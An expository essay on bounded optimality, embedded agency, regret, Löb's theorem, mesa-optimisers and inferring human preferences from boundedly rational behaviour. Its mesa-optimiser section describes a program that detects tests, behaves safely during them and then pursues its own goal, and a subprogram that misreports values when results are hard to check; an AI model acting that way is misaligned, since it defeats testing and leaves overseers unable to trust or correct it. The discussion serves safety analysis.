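An agent that minimises regret never takes the first option, and it earns 0.25, the lowest reward available. A deterministic BRIA learns to take the first option every time and earns 0.75.

The example is sound, but it is an objection only to the usual definition of regret. That definition compares the options while holding *p* fixed, although an agent that switched to the second option would also change *p* and so lower the value of both. The last column of the table instead compares the agent with the best policy, and minimising that shortfall leads to the highest reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) defines regret in this second way. Its agent uses infra-Bayesianism,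 an approach that Kosoy and Appel developed. The agent considers a set of possible descriptions of its environment and picks the policy with the best worst case. In tests on small problems, it found the best strategy for Newcomb's problem and outperformed conventional agents.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) uses another definition of regret that suits the adversarial offer. Its hypotheses describe the environment only partly and leave the rest to an adversary. The learner has to do as well as someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. For the adversarial offer, a true hypothesis is that the first option pays 1/2 and the second pays something between 0 and 1. The best guaranteed payoff is then 1/2, so an agent that always takes the first option has no regret and needs no random numbers.

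By a definition like this, a BRIA minimises regret too, because its main guarantee is that its average reward does not fall short of *L*ₜ, a guaranteed payoff, in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues' second objection was that the usual approach needs a source of randomness independent of the environment. They conceded that artificial agents nearly always have one, but did not want a theory of rational choice to depend on it. This objection does not apply to regret measured against guaranteed payoffs either.

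Kosoy and Pathak also ask for a rate of learning, which BRIA theory does not provide. They point out that if regret per round only has to vanish eventually, a learner that needs exponential time can count as efficient, because it can postpone its long computations until it has seen so much data that they take little time by comparison. They therefore require a learner that runs in polynomial time and whose total regret grows more slowly than *T* raised to some fixed exponent below 1. They found such a learner for a special case in which rewards and hypotheses are linear. Its total regret grows roughly as √*T*, and no learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. Several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so an efficient learner for them is unlikely to exist.

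### Agents that experiment with programs

A BRIA has to test any hypothesis that repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent itself expects, even one that recommends walking off a cliff. The theory counts the fall as one bad round, but a real fall could be irreversible. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), which sets out a programme for a mathematical theory of agents, calls irreversible mistakes traps. If one of two doors is fatal and nothing indicates which, no agent can learn the answer by trial and error. When traps are possible, merely approximating the strategy that does best on average can be NP-hard, even if the agent has only a few simple hypotheses.

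Kosoy proposes a metacognitive agent, which can run programs and observe their outputs as well as act on the world. It learns from the outputs what to expect from programs it has not run. Running a program seldom does lasting harm, so the agent can make mistakes in computation before it makes any in the world. For example, it might learn from a few observations that its surroundings follow a simple rule that takes too long to compute when a decision is due. Between decisions, it could discover that a longer but faster program gives the same answers, and use that program from then on.

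Like Russell and Wefald's programs, such an agent must decide which computations to run. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* criticises logical inductors because they cannot do this and do not use what they have learned to improve how they learn. The agenda has no finished design for a metacognitive agent, but it offers possible starting points, such as algorithms that learn how an unknown machine works by giving it inputs and receiving counterexamples to their guesses. In the funding proposal *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists metacognitive agents among her group's main areas of work and expects the theory to cover logical uncertainty and traps together.

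## The designer's view and the agent's own view

Bounded optimality stops the regress of deciding how to decide by leaving the final comparison of programs to a designer. This works for an engineer building a mail sorter. But an embedded agent has to reason about a world that contains it, and no one outside that world can make the comparison for it. Demski and Garrabrant raised this objection to a theory that Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring built on bounded optimality.

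### An agent that its environment runs

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, credited Russell with taking the limits of real machines into account but objected that he kept the agent and the environment separate. Nothing in his environments can damage the agent's memory or rewrite its code, so the agent is in effect immortal. A real agent that overlooked such dangers might take terrible risks.

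They removed the separation in stages. In the first, the program outputs an action and also the program that will replace it at the next step. Next, the code and memory move into the environment, which can alter both. Finally, the environment does the agent's computing as well. All that remains to choose is the initial program π₁, which may be at most *l* bits long. The best choice has the highest value V(π₁), where

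V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ *u*(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent into πₜ at step *t*, *u* is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to that step.

Orseau and Ring illustrated this with an agent in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The programmers set the initial cells in one small square, which then change only by the rules. Utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, and it may have to detect and avoid incoming patterns.

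Demski and Garrabrant objected that this defines intelligence in terms of "a sort of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from ..." and picks an agent to put into it. An embedded agent cannot leave the universe to work out how to think. They wanted a theory of rational belief for embedded agents, with foundations as strong as those probability theory gives an agent outside its world.

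The objection applies at least as strongly to bounded optimality. Russell and Subramanian's designer also starts with a set of possible environments and their probabilities, compares what every program would achieve in them, and installs the best one. The designer's agent is even less embedded, because the environment cannot alter the machine it runs on. Demski and Garrabrant did not apply the objection to bounded optimality, which their paper never mentions. A more recent paper, *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), also describes the agent from outside. In its model, the environment simulates the agent step by step, and the agent's abilities are measured by the length of the shortest program that would reproduce its behaviour.

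Whether the objection matters depends on which questions the designer's view leaves unanswered. Three problems from Demski and Garrabrant's survey are good tests of this.

### Five dollars or ten

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. It is a program that knows its own source code and the code of its world, which simply pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of this form:

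"If I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*."

The numbers *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the 5, even though this procedure looks sensible. Two facts about logic explain why. First, in standard logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. So if the agent takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get nothing" and "if I take the 10, I get a million" are both true. Second, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

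Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.
5. The agent's own formal system can prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
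6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the 10 because it can prove that taking the 10 would gain it nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the 10. Further thought does not correct the mistake. An agent with less time would have given up the search and taken the 10. However, limits on computation do not always protect an agent, because in 2016 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only a limited number of proofs.

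The example slightly favours the wrong answer, since only a proof can make the agent take the 5. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both actions lead to, and take the better action. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the world is replaced with a more complicated one that always pays the same amounts, that proof gets longer because it has to account for how the new world works. The spurious proof doesn't depend on those details and stays short, so the agent may find it first.

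Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it will take the 5, the probability of any result given that it takes the 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent has a little doubt, the probability is defined but can still be unreasonable. For example, an agent that always turns left may conclude that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to go badly, so it would keep turning left.

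The agent could instead try each action at random now and then and learn from what happens. This often works, but it fails when taking an action as a rare experiment has different results from taking it habitually. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which a predictor rewards the agent for being likely to take the 5. Suppose the predictor pays a bonus of $100 multiplied by the probability it assigns to the 5. It does not know when the agent will experiment, so the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes in an experiment, and the 10 always looks $5 better. The agent settles on the 10 and earns about $10 a round, when it could have earned about $105 by reliably taking the 5.

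Demski and Garrabrant do not expect advanced AI systems to leave $10 bills on the table. They think the example shows that the theory of choice has no good account of how an agent should think about an action it is not going to take.

Metareasoning does not fill this gap. Russell and Wefald's formula values a computation using the agent's own estimates afterward. Before the search, the agent would have taken the 10. Once it has the spurious proof, it values the 5 at $5 and the 10 at nothing, so the search appears to have gained $5, when it actually lost $5 because the agent now takes the 5 instead of the 10. The theory helps an agent decide which estimates to refine, but it assumes that refining them makes them better.

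Bounded optimality gives the right answer. A program that takes the $10 without proving anything earns $10, while the program that searches for proofs earns $5, so the designer installs the first. Demski and Garrabrant anticipated this answer and pointed out that a designer who imagines different programs in the same world has already divided that world into an agent and everything else, which they consider most of the difficulty. An agent inside the world cannot observe this division.

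The designer's answer can also cover problems with predictors, but only if the 1995 definitions are changed. Russell and Subramanian's environments respond only to the agent's actions, so they cannot include a predictor that reads whatever program the designer installs. The formula for the best program still makes sense if the environment may depend on the program. A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows which program the formula then selects. Alice draws a card, equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. He states his probability *p* that it is high, and she loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by being accurate, and he knows how Alice thinks.

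| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards only | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show the card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

When Alice holds a low card, showing it looks best because she would lose nothing by it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high. A designer who wrote Alice's program before the deal would have her never show the card.

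Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes the agent reason like this designer. In every situation, it does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Demski and Garrabrant find the results attractive, but the earlier self has to foresee every situation and choose a response to each. With four actions and ten possible observations, an agent that waits for the observation chooses among four actions, while its earlier self chooses among 4¹⁰, or about a million, complete plans. Bounded optimality puts the same burden on the designer, though the designer may have more time and a larger computer.

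Oesterheld and colleagues used the Simplified Adversarial Offer to show that bounded rational inductive agents (BRIAs) rely on neither a designer nor proofs, because they learn only from the rewards they receive. But they may get any single choice wrong.

### Trusting a better reasoner

Someone driving to a new city plans the route but not each turn of the wheel, because she trusts herself to handle the details when she gets there. An agent that improves itself or builds a successor needs to place the same trust in something that reasons better than it does, a problem called Vingean reflection. The problem does not arise in standard theory, which assumes that agents are logically omniscient. Such an agent can work out everything its successor will do if it knows the successor will act rationally.

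The agent might try to justify trusting its successor by proving that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out if both use the same formal system. The agent would have to prove "if the system proves P, then P is true" for every statement P, including "0 = 1". By the theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, so its system would be inconsistent. The agent can prove this about a successor with a weaker system, but that successor could only approve one with a still weaker system. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013, and safety theorists call it the Löbian obstacle.

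An agent that trusts its future self without any reason can fail in a different way. If it has to press a button eventually, it can rely every day on its future self to press it tomorrow, and so never press it. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the results that avoided both problems by 2019 covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers with a fixed threshold.

The obstacle also arises outside MIRI's models. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form certain sentences about its own beliefs. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper proposes two alternatives that avoid the contradiction.

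Metareasoning suggests a less demanding kind of trust. Russell and Wefald relied on statistics about how much further search had improved their programs' moves in the past, without proving that it would do so again. An agent could similarly hand over to a successor the kinds of decisions that the successor had handled well in trials. This needs no proof, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. However, an agent wants a better reasoner mainly for decisions that it cannot check, and it has few statistics on those. Logical inductors do come to trust their own later prices, but this result concerns beliefs in the long run, not the goals of a successor.

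Under bounded optimality, the question of how an agent should choose a successor hardly arises. Orseau and Ring thought it reasonable to read Russell's definition as covering programs that rewrite themselves. A program that hands control to a bad successor achieves less, so the best program chooses good successors, but the definition doesn't specify how it recognises them.

Russell and Subramanian's theorem on learning does not help either, because their learner is outside the agent, which never evaluates a change to itself. They named agents with a learner inside as one of the most interesting open questions. They saw that their results would not carry over, because such theorems require problems to keep coming from the same distribution, and an agent that learns may affect which problems it meets later. They left these agents, including those that would have to keep rewriting themselves,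 to future work. Vingean reflection studies such agents.

### Searches that find other optimisers

Writing a program that searches for a good translation system is easier than writing the translation system itself. If the problem is hard enough and the search powerful enough, the search may return a program that itself looks for ways to achieve some goal. Safety theorists call the original search the base optimiser and the program it finds a mesa-optimiser. The program's goal must lead to good results in the cases that the search tried, but it can differ from the designer's goal. For example, a search for a pizza-making system might return one whose goal is to knead dough. Evolution similarly selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

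Demski and Garrabrant worry most about a mesa-optimiser that works out it is being tested, does what the designers want until the test is over, and then pursues its own goal.

In theory, bounded optimality excludes a program that does serious harm after its release, because the value V is an average over the environments the agent will really face, and such a program scores badly. But the designer cannot calculate V for a complicated program and has to estimate it from tests. Russell and Subramanian's theorem limits her expected loss only if the test problems come from the same distribution as the real ones. Even then, a program that causes a disaster in one episode in a million has a 99% chance of getting through 10,000 tests without one. A program that recognises tests and behaves safely only during them will pass however many the designer runs.

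The mail sorter's memory resets after every letter, so it cannot count letters and misbehave on the millionth. It could still react to an unusual mark on an envelope. Agents that remember their past lack this partial protection.

Demski and Garrabrant use a simple model to show how little testing can prove. The designers want a program that prints only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. They cannot understand the code, so they watch the output. Let BB(*L*) be the longest time that any program of length *L* takes to print its first 0, among those that eventually print one. To be certain that a program of this length is safe, the designers would have to see BB(*L*) 1s. This number grows faster than any computable function. The average wait does too, because it is at least BB(*L*) divided by the number of programs, which grows only exponentially.

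On a machine with bounded memory, the wait has a calculable limit. A program that runs in eight megabytes without outside input can be in at most 2^(2²⁶) different states. If it has not printed a 0 after that many steps, it has repeated a state and will never print one. But nobody could watch for that many steps, so the limit is useless in practice.

The alternative is to understand the program, but work on bounded optimality suggests that this may be hard. Russell and Subramanian expected optimal designs to be arcane. They agreed with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had considered how a philosophy department should choose its doctoral students and concluded that the best procedure might be neither elegant nor illuminating. This did not trouble them, because someone who can prove that a design is the best doesn't need to see why it works. Without such a proof, all one has is an arcane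 program found by search, which Demski and Garrabrant advise people not to trust.

An agent that uses metareasoning can make a related mistake, because it treats the result of a computation as honest information. Suppose action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 0.5 on average. A subprogram whose own goal is to get B chosen always reports that B is worth 0.8. The agent switches to B and credits the subprogram with a gain of 0.2, when it has lost 0.1 on average. The agent can correct this by later comparing the reports with the results, unless the subprogram misleads it only when the result will be hard to check.

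### A standard for programs and an account of reasoning

A defender of bounded optimality can reply that a specification need not be a procedure. For example, the shortest route through 50 cities is clearly defined, even though the definition does not help anyone find it. Demski and Garrabrant would find this reply hard to dismiss, since they hold that the answers to their own puzzles do not need to be runnable. They compare themselves to a theoretical computer scientist whose model is too slow to use but helps explain the programs people do use.

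An embedded agent faces a problem of self-reference because calculating the consequences of its actions changes the world. Orseau and Ring responded by valuing every agent within the limits that the world sets and selecting the one with the highest value, rather than by defining an agent that can cope with the problem. The selected agent deals with self-reference to whatever extent is worthwhile.

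This is a sound standard for judging programs. The program that takes the $5 fails it, and designers can use it to test any proposed method of reasoning by the results of the programs that use that method. But it does not answer Demski and Garrabrant's objection, which was about what good reasoning consists of for an agent inside the world, not about whether the definition is practical. A definition that mentions only results leaves that question open.

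Others have been disappointed with the theory for similar reasons. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls Orseau and Ring's framework elegant but denies that it is the basis for solving the problem of embedded agents. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) grant that the most extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

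Wyeth and Hutter prefer an approach in which the agent itself can reason about agents like it. AIXI cannot, because it is more powerful than any environment it considers. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, if the world contains a second AIXI, the true environment is not among the first one's hypotheses. In 2015 MIRI researchers and a colleague solved this problem with reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program will ever stop. A reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult it, and it answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. An agent with such an oracle can include equally powerful agents in its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, partly because an anytime algorithm can approximate the agent.

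The most direct way to include AIXI in its own model of the world is to have it predict its actions by the same rules as its observations. For some sequences of actions, this agent provably never properly learns a world in which each reward simply equals the action before it. If the agent rescales its probabilities so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic world. Nobody knows whether the original agent would ever choose a sequence of actions that misleads it.

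These theories describe the world from the agent's position, as Demski and Garrabrant wanted. But an agent with a reflective oracle still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter find it unclear how the theory applies to an agent that improves itself. Bounded optimality does account for limited computing power, and it remains more useful to an engineer whose problem is small enough.

### Evolution and training as designers

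The designer can also be part of the world. Orseau and Ring wrote that genuine choice belongs to whoever writes the agent's initial program, but that programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent is a product of the world's initial conditions. As Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge, human brains evolved without anyone understanding these puzzles. Training could produce an AI system in the same way.

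If evolution or training takes the designer's place, the theory doesn't need an impossible observer. But neither process finds the best of all programs. Each keeps whatever did well in the cases that happened to come up, while V also counts cases that have not come up yet. Because of this difference, a program with its own goal can survive the selection. So this defence of the definition relies on the kind of process that produces unintended optimisers.

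Evolution's success shows that limited agents can reason well enough to take the $10, but it does not explain how they reason. A person asked what would happen if she took the $5 may give an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind, and still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decisions involve something nobody yet knows how to formalise.

### People as designers

The most important reply for AI safety is that aligning an AI system is a designer's problem. People choose which program to run, so they can treat the five-and-ten problem as a warning against one way of building an agent and build it another way. Soares and Fallenstein's agenda was addressed to people who would one day design such systems.

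I think this reply is largely right about who needs the theory, but it credits the designer with knowledge that people do not have.

People are also smaller than the world and cannot list everything it might contain. Orseau and Ring admitted that they greatly lacked insight into ρ, their symbol for the universe we live in. The choice of program depends heavily on ρ once the environment can read the agent's code. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no program is best in every environment.

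An AI system that builds a successor is also a designer, and must judge something more capable than itself. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. Even if people choose the first version of a self-improving system well, they therefore can't know whether it will stay aligned without knowing how it judges changes to itself.

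Bounded optimality also takes the designer's utility function as given. For Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, the designer only has to value four outcomes: a letter goes to the right bin, the wrong bin or the reject bin, or the machine jams. Even so, if she mistakenly values a rejected letter no more than a misdirected one, the best program will sort a letter by any reading of its address, however doubtful.

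Nobody knows how to list all the outcomes and their values for a system that can act widely in the world. A better search for the best program makes any omission from the list more harmful, because it finds programs that exploit the omission more fully. The theory can help a designer who already has the right utility function, but much of alignment work is finding one.

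## Inferring preferences from people who cannot compute everything

If designers cannot write down everything people want, a machine might be able to infer it by watching what people do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's choices and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function gives a score to each possible outcome or action. Stuart Russell and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for this in 2000. The program also has to assume something about how people's goals lead to their choices.

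The usual assumption is that people are noisily rational: they make random mistakes, but make worse ones less often. If U(*a*) is the value of action *a*, the probability of choosing it is proportional to e^(βU(*a*)), and a higher β means fewer mistakes. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that this model can account for unsystematic mistakes, but not for other ways of being only approximately rational.

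Suppose someone would rather have salad than cake for lunch, but she passes a bakery on the way to the salad bar and gives in and buys cake every day. A program with β = 1 compares two hypotheses: that she values salad one unit more than cake, and that she values cake one unit more than salad. Each cake she buys multiplies the odds of the wrong hypothesis by *e*, or about 2.7. If the program starts with even odds, after ten lunches it assigns the wrong hypothesis about 22,000 times the probability of the right one.

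### One choice, two explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a program could learn a person's goals and mistakes together, without assuming much about either. They described a person as a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's reasoning ability and all her biases. Her behaviour is then

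π = *p*(R)

The program's only input is π, the person's policy, which specifies what she would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the program has the complete policy to make its task as easy as possible.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one of the 990 hands that Bob could hold would beat it. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he holds the one better hand. The two goals are exact opposites here, but each can explain her call if paired with a different way of estimating who will win.

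The same thing happens with a person's whole behaviour. Someone who always takes $10 rather than $5 fits all of these descriptions:

| Goal | Planning method |
|---|---|
| To have more money | Choose the best action for the goal. |
| To have less money | Choose the worst action for the goal. |
| None | Behave in one fixed way, whatever the goal. |
| To do exactly what she does | Choose the action with the highest immediate reward. |

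Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The explanations in the last two rows need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The second row reverses both the goal and the method of the first, which adds almost nothing to the program's length.

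A sensible account of a real person is probably longer than the last two, because it would have to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for wine, and why it affects what she will pay for chocolate even more. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the odd explanations are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but they offered only informal arguments that the sensible one is more complex. Even if the sensible one is no more complex, simplicity cannot distinguish it from its reversal.

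More observation would not help either, since the program already has a complete description of Alice's behaviour. Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not get from observation. They called these normative assumptions and argued that a program would need some too.

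### People as good users of limited computation

One candidate comes from psychology. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, proposed modelling people as making the best use of limited time and mental resources. They took the idea from bounded optimality, as Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum had also done. For a brain that can carry out a set *H* of mental methods, the resource-rational method is

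*h*\* = argmax E[utility of the result − cost of the thinking], taken over all *h* in *H*

The person does not have to solve this equation. Evolution and learning may already have produced the best method, or something close to it. A psychologist who uses the approach specifies a problem, the available mental operations, and the time and effort each takes, then derives the best method and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, she revises her assumptions and tries again.

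This can explain choices that look irrational. If one of two buttons pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, pressing the first every time wins 70% of rounds. People tend instead to press each about as often as it pays, which wins only 58%. Someone who imagines a single outcome and acts on it will do this. Lieder and Griffiths report an analysis by Vul and colleagues in which imagining only one outcome is best when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. The best number of outcomes to imagine grows with the stakes, and people do press the better button more consistently when more money is involved. An observer who knew how people were choosing would not conclude from their presses of the worse button that they sometimes want to lose.

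Resource rationality could supply the assumption about planning that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. If a program knows which mental methods a person can use and what they cost her, each possible goal predicts particular behaviour, including particular mistakes. The program can then compare goals by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(goal) × P(behaviour | best method for that goal)

This excludes a person who always chooses the worst action for her goal, and one who behaves the same way whatever her goal is. It does not exclude the person in the last row of the table, whose goal is to do exactly what she does. She always achieves it with hardly any thought, so she is perfectly resource-rational.

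To exclude her, the program also needs an assumption about goals. A preference for simple goals would help, because once the planning method is fixed, her goal has to contain a full description of her behaviour. Simplicity may therefore work with resource rationality even though it fails alone. But a person's real values may be complicated too, and the program would then be biased against them.

### Watching people plan

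In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues tested how close people come to the best use of limited thought. They recruited 60 people online and excluded nine who did not follow the instructions or failed a comprehension check. Each participant solved 30 problems by choosing one of six three-step routes through a set of locations. Each location was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Participants had to click on a location to see its value, and they lost one point for each click. The clicks recorded what they considered and when they stopped.

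A route chosen without uncovering anything earns zero points on average. The best planning strategy earned 9.33 points per problem after deducting points for clicks, and participants earned 6.54. Participants took the best route given what they had uncovered in 98.6% of problems, so nearly all of the shortfall came from how they searched.

About 45% of participants' planning decisions differed from the best strategy, but many of these mistakes mattered little, and they still achieved 86.8% of the highest possible value of computation. Most mistakes were clicking on the wrong location (65.5%) or stopping too early (28.3%), and participants rarely stopped too late.

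The best strategy also predicted people's clicks better than standard search methods did, though not very well. It scored 0.115 on a scale from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (perfect prediction), and the next best model scored 0.083. People varied greatly. One participant's planning never agreed with the best strategy, while another's agreed 81% of the time.

People often passed over a better route, so a program given only their routes might infer that they did not care much about points. If it also had their clicks, it could determine that they had not found the better route. However, Callaway and colleagues chose both the goal and the cost of thinking. Outside the laboratory, where a program has to learn what people want, neither is known for certain.

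### Recovering goals from failed plans

Some researchers have built specific human limits into the program that infers a person's goal. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Such a program can allow for the possibility that a woman who buys cake is giving in to temptation. If she sometimes takes a longer route to avoid the bakery, that explanation fits her behavior much better than a simple love of cake.

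Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled the difficulty of planning itself. Their simulated agent searches for a plan until it has used up a randomly chosen budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. In one maze, its goal is a blue gem, but it uses its first key on a nearby door when it should have collected two other keys beforehand, and it never gets the gem. The observing program keeps many hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, the program extends the plans and gives less weight to hypotheses that fit the moves badly. It correctly infers that the goal is the blue gem.

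The researchers compared this program with one that assumes noisy rationality. They also tested a second version of the noisy-rationality program that received the agent's routes in advance, so that it could concentrate its computing on the relevant situations. The table shows how often each program ranked the true goal first after the agent had made three-quarters of its moves.

| Task | Possible goals | Bounded planner | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with routes given in advance |
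|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Reaching a gem in a maze | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the maze and the server task, the ordinary noisy-rationality program did no better than guessing, because it has to work out how to behave in every situation for every goal and these tasks have too many situations. When it was given the routes in advance, it did slightly better than the bounded-planner program at this stage. So the main advantage of modelling a limited planner here was that the observer had less to compute. The comparison also favours the bounded-planner program somewhat, because the agent's flawed plans came from the same model that the program assumed.

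A small test with five people is more informative about human mistakes. The program ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to infer goals from ten runs through the maze, six of which were inefficient or failed. The program's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rationality program that had the routes in advance. If people share normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, this result suggests that the bounded-planner model captures some of them.

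All these programs chose from a list of at most 20 goals, which excluded strange goals such as performing exactly the actions the person performed. Later work has relaxed this restriction. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a program that proposes goals as a person acts. If someone puts an *i* on top of an *n*, the program may propose that she is spelling "pink", then drop that goal when she puts a *t* on the *p*. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a method for robots that learn from a few demonstrations. It represents a goal as a computer program, which can specify subgoals, their order and physical constraints, and it models the demonstrator's limits both in choosing steps and in planning movements. Goals written as programs can cover far more of what people might want than a short list can, but a sufficiently flexible program could also specify the demonstration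 itself as the goal.

### Costs chosen to fit

A resource-rational explanation is only as good as its account of people's limits, and a researcher can often choose limits that make almost any behaviour look optimal. For Simon's house seller, the best aspiration level is 0.8 if each look at an offer costs 0.02. An aspiration level of 0.5 is optimal if each look costs 0.125, and 0.95 is optimal if each look costs 0.00125. The researcher also cannot separate the cost from the goal by observing her choices, because she would behave in exactly the same way if she cared ten times as much about money and minded each viewing ten times as much.

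In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths' paper, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complained that the theory does not restrict what counts as a cognitive limit, so researchers can blame lack of time in one study, memory in another and attention in a third. Bates and his colleagues proposed measuring every limit by the amount of information that a mental system can carry.

Lieder and Griffiths replied that this measure suits memory and perception but does not cover how much computation a person can do with the information. They added that researchers should measure limits independently where possible, or test a model on behaviour it was not designed to explain. In principle, this is the right answer to the objection. An observer who had measured how much the house seller minds each viewing could work out how much she cares about money. But Lieder and Griffiths admit that such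 measurements are still difficult and often require further assumptions.

Wrong assumptions about an agent's limits can greatly affect how well a program infers its goals. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had the simulated agent use a cruder way of judging its progress with the blocks than the observing program assumed, the program's success rate fell from 87% to 43%. Part of the drop may have occurred because the agent's behaviour was harder to interpret under any model. In the maze, the success rate rose from 73% to 90% when the agent judged distances better than the program assumed, which made its goal easier to infer.

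Armstrong and Mindermann had a more basic doubt. They recognised that one might explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environment where humans evolved, but they thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. Such an explanation would also treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. Lieder and Griffiths allow for learning during a person's life as well as evolution, so their theory does not depend entirely on this assumption. But they suggest that human memory may suit our ancestors' problems better than present ones. If so, a program would need information about which environment a habit is adapted to before it could infer a goal from that habit.

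### A working assumption or a true one

Other commentators gave examples of ordinary human errors that seemed far from the best use of limited cognitive resources. Lieder and Griffiths replied that they assume resource-rationality in order to generate hypotheses about how the mind works, which they then test. They do not claim that people are perfectly resource-rational, and they said the assumption can be useful for this purpose even if it is false.

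Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, makes a stronger case for this method. He compares it to research on gravity after Newton, in which astronomers calculated how the planets should move and treated each remaining discrepancy as a clue to something they had left out. If people systematically depart from the best strategy, the departure may reveal a mental limit that nobody had noticed. Researchers can add this limit to the model, work out the new best strategy and look for the next discrepancy. For example, Callaway and colleagues' participants preferred to look at the first step of a route before the later ones, although the best strategy did not give the first step priority. The researchers suggested that imagining an action in a future situation may take more effort than imagining one in the present.

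This defence works well for psychology, where the experimenter usually sets the goal. If participants are trying to earn points, a discrepancy probably reflects how they think. When the goal is unknown, the same discrepancy could mean that the program has the wrong limits or the wrong goal. A machine that acts on a false assumption may pursue something that nobody wants, which is worse than a wasted psychology experiment. It is safest to measure people's limits in tasks where their goals are known, then use those measurements to infer goals elsewhere. This works only if the limits are similar in both settings, which is doubtful when the measurements come from a game with 17-minute sessions and are applied to decisions throughout a person's life.

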